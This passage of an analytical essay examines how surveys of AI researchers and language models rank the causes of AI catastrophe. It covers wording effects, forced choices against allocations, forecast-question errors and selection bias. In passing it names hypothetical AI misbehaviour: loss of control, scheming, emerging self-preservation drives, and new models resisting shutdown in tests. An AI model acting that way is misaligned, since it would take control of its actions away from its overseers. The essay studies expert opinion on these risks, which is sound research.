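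The Delphi study of 24 risks is harder to check. Its experts didn't divide probability among the risks, so the length of the list shouldn't have pulled their answers towards equal shares. But for each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and an even split would have put 20 points on "catastrophic". For the five risks closest to the failure mechanisms, the average number of points on "catastrophic" ranged from 16.6 to 21.5.

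That could be a coincidence. The experts did more than split the points evenly, because some risks averaged well below 20% and every average fell when they assumed better safeguards. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far lower probabilities for a much deadlier catastrophe, and it didn't have to spread points over five levels, one of which was catastrophe. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Saeri and colleagues could test this by giving some experts a scale with more levels below "catastrophic".

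### Three wordings of the extinction question

The best direct evidence of how wording affects estimates of AI risk comes from a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading conferences or journals. The survey randomly assigned respondents different wordings of several questions, so that differences between the groups' answers would show the effect of the wording.

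Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The full averages are in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
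| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row is logically awkward. Every catastrophe that happens because humans can't control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, but AI advances could also lead to extinction through misuse or war. The question about control is therefore narrower and should have drawn the same answer or a lower one.

Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should produce groups with nearly the same beliefs. If the two wordings had the same effect, a gap between the means as large as 3.2 points would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. The 2022 edition of the survey had far fewer respondents but showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

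The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Here the proportion who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, just enough to pass half.

One explanation, from support theory, is that "inability to control" suggests a specific scenario, which may bring more evidence to mind than the vaguer "future AI advances". Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans lost control. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

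These answers can't be used to work out a conditional share for loss of control, because dividing the mean for the narrow question by the mean for the broad one gives 120% (19.4/16.2), and dividing the medians gives 200%. Survey designers who want shares have to ask for them directly, or at least ask the same respondents both questions so that the respondents notice the conflict.

In *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics of the survey, Grace defends the main result using the logical relation between the questions. If some respondents put the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, then the group must think the overall risk is at least 5%. This is reasonable as a lower limit. But the same argument applied to the control question alone would put the overall risk at 10% or more, while respondents asked directly about the overall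 risk gave a median of 5%.

All respondents received a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-term outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One might have expected a higher figure than for the extinction questions, since respondents had to assume very powerful AI and could count terrible outcomes other than extinction.

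Partition dependence could explain the lower mean. An even split gives each outcome 20% when there are five, but 50% when there are two (humanity is destroyed or it isn't). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the five-outcome question had a mean of 14% in 2022, much closer to the 15.7% for "future AI advances".

Wording may also have affected the Harvard audience's much higher answers to a version of the AI Impacts question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers added "unimpeded" in brackets and had people choose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number, but the audience was too different from a sample of AI researchers to isolate the effect of these changes.

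### The dispute over the survey's framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to asking people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher expects. He also said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred careful analysis of each risk to a survey that asks how much people should worry.

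Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying the mechanism.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. In *FAQ*, she adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about it, and that the survey shows this is false. She notes that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction in the survey.

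Dietterich's point about assuming that such machines will exist applies to the five-outcome question but not to the three extinction questions, which don't include that assumption and drew higher mean answers. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the survey's main result. His broader worry is harder to answer. Someone who had never considered extinction might write 5% because the question made it seem like a serious possibility, and comparing questions that all mention extinction wouldn't reveal this.

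An experiment by Karger and colleagues suggests that such an effect can be very large. They gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way. Grace points out that nobody had repeated this result, and that it doesn't show which answers are more accurate. She also doubts that researchers write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%, because they could easily have written 0% or 1%. That is a good reason to reject the lowest figures, but researchers who write 5% may still believe the risk is 1% or 2%.

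The control question comes closest to specifying a mechanism, and it drew the highest estimates. Addressing Van Erven's complaint with more specific questions would make the answers more informative about mechanisms, but support theory predicts that it would also raise many of the estimates.

### Ratings of concern

The survey also listed 11 scenarios and asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The options were none, a little, substantial and extreme. These are the scenarios that the most respondents considered worthy of substantial or extreme concern:

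| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Neither of the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals made the top five. When ranked by extreme concern alone, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals that reduce humans' role in decisions came tenth.

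A reader who saw only this list might conclude that AI researchers worry more about misuse than misalignment, while one who saw only the control question from the same survey might conclude the opposite. Part of the difference is that the control question was about extinction, while the list was about scenarios that might deserve concern within thirty years. Grace and colleagues also warn that the answers don't show whether a scenario caused concern because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

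Ratings like these avoid the pull towards equal shares, at least in its simplest form. Respondents could be extremely concerned about all 11 scenarios, so adding a twelfth wouldn't force them to lower their other ratings. But the choice of scenarios still matters because, as with the car that wouldn't start, dangers left off the list mostly went uncounted. Only 115 respondents added a danger of their own under "other", although three quarters of those rated it a substantial or extreme concern. Writing in an answer takes effort, so the number who had another danger in mind was probably higher.

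AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in May 2026. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could share that opinion about policy while disagreeing completely about which mechanism makes those systems dangerous.

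## Do open questions, forced choices and forecasts give the same ranking?

Two studies from 2026 put malicious use at opposite ends of the ranking. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*). More of them mentioned malicious use than any other worry. Kauk asked 241 language models to choose the primary cause of an AI catastrophe, and hardly any chose malicious use.

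| | O’Donovan and colleagues: answers that mention it | Kauk: answers that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 0% |
| Loss of control | 4.0% ("alignment and control"), 3.4% ("existential risk") | 88% |
| Competition | 3.2% ("profit-driven"), 0.2% ("geopolitics") | 10% |

The studies also differ in who answered, when they answered and what they were asked to imagine, so we can't tell from the table how much of the contrast comes from the question format. The details of each study give a better idea.

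### What one thing worries you most?

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) object to surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, including the AI Impacts survey. They think such surveys treat AI researchers as if they could see into the future and leave no room for other ways of describing the risk. They therefore asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

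In June and July 2024, researchers emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, 3,718 of whom answered the open question.

With so many answers, chance would move the 3.4% for existential risk by only about half a percentage point either way. Non-response could distort it more. If 10% of the people who didn't reply would have named existential risk, the figure for everyone invited would be close to 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some bias of this kind, since people who answer a survey about AI's effects on society are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it.

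The team first tried sorting the answers with software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and applied them to all the answers, giving each answer up to three. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer received between one and two categories. The 3.4% is the proportion of answers that mentioned existential risk, sometimes along with something else.

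Some categories are hard to tell apart. The team defines "malicious use" as intentional harm and "misuse", which appeared in 9.9% of the answers, as incorrect or inappropriate use. But the team's sample answer for misuse describes a powerful tool that people could misuse "in the wrong hands", which sounds at least as much like malicious use. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam also notes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it was often unclear who would misuse AI or whether they would intend harm.

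The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the worries. "Alignment and control", "existential risk", advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) are all separate categories. Together, these five could cover up to 12% of the answers, which would put them ahead of malicious use. But merging malicious use with misuse would give a category of up to 20.5%, so worries about what people do with AI would probably come first again.

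The same respondents also ticked items on a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Disinformation was also prominent in the written answers, 8.8% of which mentioned false or misleading content. The other two came up less often there: privacy in 4.0% of answers, training data in 1.1%, security in 1.2% and fraud in 0.9%. Many people evidently agree that cybercrime is a problem when they see it on a list, but few would name it as their greatest worry. This is stronger evidence of a format effect than the contrast with Kauk's study, because the respondents were the same.

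### Is a worry a probability?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than a potential superintelligence. On this reading, researchers worry mainly about how people will use AI and the harm that will follow. The team recommends that policymakers work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

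The open question avoids a criticism made of the AI Impacts survey, that it put extinction into people's heads. Some respondents also compared mechanisms without being asked to. One wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and instead blamed armed forces and profit-hungry companies that use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit.

But how much a researcher worries about a risk can differ from how likely she thinks it is. She might be nearly certain that AI will fill elections with fake videos and also give it a 5% chance of causing human extinction, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. If she thinks about the fake videos every day, she may well write "misinformation" and be counted among the roughly 97% who didn't mention existential risk, even though she thinks extinction is far more likely than most people would accept. Another researcher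 might put extinction at only 1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

Another problem is that the question asks for only one worry, so a respondent's second-greatest worry usually goes unrecorded. The survey therefore can't distinguish a population that dismisses existential risk from one in which almost everybody ranks it second.

Other survey answers also fit the "normal technology" reading poorly. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Worries seem to partly reflect expectations, but even most people who expect AGI named something else.

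The recommendation to policymakers would follow if researchers thought extinction too unlikely to be worth preparing for, but a list of worries doesn't show that, and the open question didn't ask about it. Karanam describes the answers more modestly, as insight into how the people closest to AI currently see its risks rather than as predictions. She also says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

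The answers were also more than a year and a half old when the paper appeared in March 2026. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that researchers gave them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers may worry about different things now.

### Choosing one cause

Kauk asked each model the question five times on 6 November 2026, and repeated this at every reasoning level the model offered. The four causes appeared in a random order each time, so the result doesn't depend on rogue AI being first on the list. At their default settings, 221 of the 241 models chose rogue AI in most of their runs.

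The wording of the question may have favored rogue AI. The outcome included permanent disempowerment, which is close to describing a successful AI takeover, and the prompt defined rogue AI as the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. Some of the examples of malicious use, such as propaganda and censorship, are much harder to connect with extinction. For scenarios in which a race between companies leads to a takeover, models also had to pick either the race or the takeover as the "most important driver".

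Even with perfect descriptions, asking respondents to choose one cause would reveal little about how much of the risk they assign to each. In the earlier example, all hundred respondents gave rogue AI 40% of the risk, and all chose it in the forced choice, so it received 100% of the answers. If they had instead divided 100% among the causes, its share would have been 40%.

The average shares could vary widely without changing Kauk's result. With four options, a cause can come first with little more than 25% if the others are just behind. If 88% of respondents put rogue AI first, its average share could therefore be as low as 0.88 × 25% = 22%, with the other 12% giving it nothing. It could be as high as 94% if the 88% gave it everything and the other 12% gave it nearly half. Malicious use could have come a close second for every respondent, so a result of 0% is compatible with an average share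 of almost 50%.

Forced choices and average allocations can also produce different rankings. Suppose 60 people assign 40% of the risk to rogue AI, 35% to misuse and 25% to a race, while another 40 assign 80% to misuse and 10% to each of the other two. In a forced choice, rogue AI would get 60 votes to misuse's 40. But in the average allocation, misuse would get 53% and rogue AI 28%.

Because "rogue AI" combines several mechanisms, a forced choice is especially sensitive to how the list divides them. Imagine a hundred people who all hold the views in the first column of numbers below, and who think the four forms of rogue AI are equally likely:

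| Cause | Share everyone gives it | Votes if rogue AI is one option | Votes if rogue AI is four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 40% (four forms at 10% each) | 100 | 0 |
| Malicious use | 21% | 0 | 100 |
| AI race | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Organizational failures | 19% | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the option takes rogue AI from every vote to none, although nobody has changed their mind. In an allocation, its total would stay at 40%, or perhaps rise a little because of the unpacking effects psychologists have found. Splitting a category tends to increase its total in an allocation but can move it out of first place in a forced choice.

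The models' similarity to one another probably also made the result more lopsided. If respondents nearly all hold the same view, a cause that is only slightly ahead on average wins almost every vote, whereas it would lose many if they disagreed. Kauk found that the models agreed far more than people do about the total risk. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among AI researchers who answered the same question. The models may agree just as closely about causes, in which case the 88% could come from a large lead or a small one.

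Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, which gives some support to the idea that the models echo published polls. More models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk warns that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

### When a forecast isn't a probability

Asking for a number avoids the problems of a single choice only if everyone agrees on what the number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on this point in 2025.

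The institute showed its expert panel three scenarios for the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

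Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than 55%.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions. The report's main text described the results as answers to the first, a footnote described the second, and the panel had actually answered the third. The examples below all concern someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance:

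| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 28%, if she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of getting it wrong either way |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35%, if she expects 85% to choose it after rapid progress and 20% to choose it otherwise |

The second answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1 = 0.284. The third is an average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which gives 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

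Even the third answer depends on how the institute scores forecasts. It penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the result she thinks more likely.

Conversely, someone with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. But nobody knows what the real experts expected of the panel, or how many noticed what the question was asking. According to titotal, one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

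The wording matters for estimates of AI risk because the panel's later forecasts of catastrophe depended on the speed of progress. In Wave 9, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Combining these into one figure requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If everything else counts as slow, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a combined risk of 3.8%, and a 5% chance gives 2.4%.

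The institute asked about the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a forecast of rapid progress hard to score. The vote will be easy to count, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question can help with stubborn respondents, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens may still be able to predict what his colleagues will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and one who thinks the panel answers at random could give the same number.

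By early December, the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, since it concerned one of 18 questions.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that panel members who expected less had no option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so people who expected even slower progress could choose the slow one. They can then answer the question, but the slow scenario's percentage includes people who expect almost no progress, much as any fifth cause had to be counted under one of Kauk's four.

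Not all of the panel's later questions take this form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question about the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This answer is a probability, but it is about what the panel will agree on.

### What to settle before asking

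Researchers can catch such mistakes by writing the sentence that will report the result before they send out the question. Someone who hopes to write "experts attribute 30% of the risk of extinction from AI to misuse" can see that she needs to ask for a share of extinction risk, define misuse and set a deadline. Asking experts to list their worries or choose just one will not give her that percentage.

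An open question can ask about likelihood rather than worry. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked roughly 1,450 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. A survey of AI researchers could similarly ask for the most likely causes of an AI catastrophe. It would make sense to ask this before respondents see anyone else's list, and then have them divide 100% among a fixed set of causes that includes "other". A forced choice would be unnecessary, because the allocation shows which cause each person puts first as well as how much weight they give the others, which a forced choice can't show.

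The written answers also need coding rules. Before seeing the results, a team could decide where to put an answer about AI "in the wrong hands" and which categories to merge, so that the ranking doesn't depend on choices made afterwards. Two people could then code the same answers separately, and the team could publish how often they agreed.

Language models make it easier to test how the question format affects the ranking. A person who has just divided 100% among four causes will remember that answer when asked to pick one, but a model can answer each question in a new conversation. Kauk's study could therefore be repeated with the same models answering an open question, a forced choice and an allocation, with rogue AI listed as one option or split into four. This would measure how much each format changes the ranking when the respondents stay the same, though it wouldn't reveal the true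 causes of a future catastrophe.

Human respondents also need time and a reason to answer carefully. Murphy and colleagues pay their panel, provide background data, and specify how they will judge each result. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They also tie rewards to proper scoring rules, under which people do best by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, and the penalty is the squared error, her expected penalty is

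p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. Someone who believes 23% expects a penalty of about 0.18 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 50%.

This works only if someone can eventually check what happened. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability, which may be impossible to score, and then asking a separate, scorable question about the panel. Nobody can pay out on a forecast of human extinction, so a survey about its causes has to rely on the direct question. The survey could also include scored questions about smaller events, such as how many cyberattacks by AI systems a named database will record next year, to find out which respondents forecast well.

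## Does the answer depend on who is asked?

Which failure mechanism ranks highest can depend on who is answering as well as on the question. For example, someone who thinks AI systems will never have goals of their own will give scheming a share close to zero however the question is worded. But surveys that compare people with different backgrounds have mostly asked how worried they are about AI in general, so much of the evidence about which mechanism each group would name is indirect.

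### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. AI safety researchers made up 9%, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

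Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

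A tool can malfunction or be misused, but it can't scheme. One respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another saw the danger in slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than in rogue AI. Field didn't ask anyone to divide the risk among mechanisms, so it isn't clear how much the shares would differ between the clusters.

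These are the average ratings for five of the nine statements in the survey, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
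| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups nearly agree that self-preservation drives will emerge, but they disagree strongly about whether people could always switch the systems off. The safety researchers' averages are shaky, though. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

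The clusters are also groups of beliefs, not of people. Across the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite clusters.

### Does knowledge lead to concern, or concern to knowledge?

Field also asked how well people knew several concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the proportion who had heard of it.)

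People who knew the concept better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their overseers. Only 15% of those who knew it well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

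Some of that gap may come from the safety researchers. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AI off. The seven safety researchers' average was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, removing them would raise the share who agreed from 15% to about 21%, still well below 41%.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if people who were already worried sought out the research. A person's friends and colleagues could also both make them worried and teach them the field's vocabulary.

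In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents were randomly assigned one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If people were unconcerned because they hadn't encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Responses shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is a weak test, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and people can't learn much from a short passage.

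*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard that lasted about an hour. Soares spoke about the danger of extinction from AI, and a moderator then put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

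Newcomers can evidently become more worried when they hear the arguments. The newcomers started with estimates similar to the experts' and ended with higher ones, so the increase doesn't mean they learned what the experts already knew. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The similar starting points don't show that knowledge and concern are unrelated, either. The audience chose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who knew little about the subject and weren't worried about it probably didn't come.

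*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. Since they still disagreed after such a long discussion, missing information is unlikely to explain the difference.

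### Frontier labs and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs (the companies building the most capable models), and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

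In 18 of the interviews, the researcher described automated research as something that would make other AI risks worse. As one put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." This answer doesn't fit easily into a list of mechanisms. Someone with this view might expect the eventual catastrophe to come through misuse, scheming or a race, and a survey that asked her to divide 100% among those three would not record what worried her most.

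The figure of 20 out of 25 is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through workshops, professional contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. Those who did had spent much of the interview discussing automated research before they compared it with other risks.

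The differences between labs and universities are more informative. Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The lab researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that people who raise it in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

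The participants explained this divide in several ways. One former lab researcher attributed it to lab staff's first-hand experience of how fast the systems had improved, which would mean that they know something academics don't. Others said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs, and sceptics pointed out that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Former lab staff could help separate these explanations, since they have seen the progress but no longer work for the companies. The study included only four of them, too few to settle the question, and they had mixed views about the path to automation.

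### Two questions from 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Soares is now president, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who answered, the mean estimate was about 30% for insufficient research and 40% for unintended behaviour, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

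The difference between people's answers to the two questions shows how much of the danger they thought research could remove. One respondent gave 20% for insufficient research and 90% for unintended behaviour, because they thought avoiding disaster would take far more than technical work. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, thought alignment might be impossible, developers might apply a solution badly, or competition might stop them from using it. A few gave the higher figure to insufficient research, one of them because they thought some dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions.

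Answers varied with the type of work respondents did. At five research organisations, including MIRI and OpenAI, ten of the 15 technical safety researchers who responded put the risk from insufficient research above 10%, compared with one of the four respondents who worked purely on strategy. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at these organisations would go above 10%, but 58% of the two groups combined did. Karger and colleagues found a similar error in their tournament, where people especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

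Employers made a larger difference. On unintended behaviour, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%. The mean was about 21% at OpenAI, and about 28% for all 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI. Combining MIRI with those 22 gives:

(5 × 80% + 22 × 28%) / 27 ≈ 38%

This average describes neither group, and it depends heavily on how many of the 27 worked at MIRI. With the groups' views unchanged, the average would have been 54% if half had worked there and 28% if none had.

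The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues drew on some of the same organisations, but only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Its respondents gave a mean probability of 23% for an existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause, compared with the 40% that Bensinger's respondents gave for unintended behaviour alone. The number of MIRI staff can't explain the whole gap, since Bensinger's respondents from other employers still gave a mean of 28%. The answer format may also have contributed, because Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

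### Who joins the field and who replies

People usually choose to work on a danger because they already think it is serious. Imagine 1,000 computer science students, of whom 100 consider misalignment the main danger from AI. Half of those 100 go into AI safety, but only 1% of the other 900 do. The field then has 50 people who consider misalignment the main danger and nine who don't. Even if none of them had learned anything more about AI risk since graduating, a survey of the field would find that 85% held this view, compared with 10% of the original students.

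The 50 may still be right. They may have studied the question more carefully than their classmates and entered the field because of what they found. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they would agree whether their reasons were good or bad. A survey limited to AI safety leaders, such as one from February 2026, is even more selective, because its respondents must also have stayed in the field and risen within it.

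Selection can also favour one mechanism over another. A student who worries about engineered pathogens may go into biosecurity and never receive a questionnaire about AI. The choice of conferences matters too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 AI Impacts survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

The Delphi study of 24 risks allows a partial check, because every expert also chose three top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues found that weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top both in these choices and in the specialists' severity ratings, so concern about them wasn't limited to specialists. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity.

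Non-response adds to the uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 20% of these led to a completed survey. The response rate was 38% for Bensinger, 10% for Field, and 7.6% for the University College London survey of researchers' worries. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The figure for everyone he invited could be anywhere from about 8% to about 98%, depending on what the non-respondents thought. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range.

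### How to separate knowledge from selection

Researchers could test whether studying AI risk changes people's minds by using courses that have more applicants than places. If the organisers chose among suitable applicants by lottery, the winners and losers would be equally interested in the subject on average. The researchers could ask both groups to divide the risk among mechanisms before the course and again a year later. A difference between the groups that appeared only afterwards would be an effect of the course, whereas views that both groups already held when they applied would suggest that people with those views are more likely to apply.

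The course might still persuade people without informing them, so the researchers would also need to test what participants had learned. Field asked people to rate their own familiarity with terms from the safety literature, much of which was written by people worried about AI. A fairer test would ask what particular experiments found, including those that provide evidence against the danger. To measure non-response bias, a team could pay a random sample of the people who hadn't replied to answer one short question.

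Forecasting records offer another test, since people who understand AI better should predict it better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the specialists and superforecasters on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results give no reason to prefer the specialists' higher estimates of long-term risk or the superforecasters' lower ones.

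But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions ranged from renewable energy to AI benchmarks, and someone could predict all of those well without knowing anything about scheming. To test people's understanding of mechanisms, the institute would need questions the camps disagree on, such as how often new models will resist being switched off in a particular set of tests.

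## What happens to the shares when one catastrophe has several causes?

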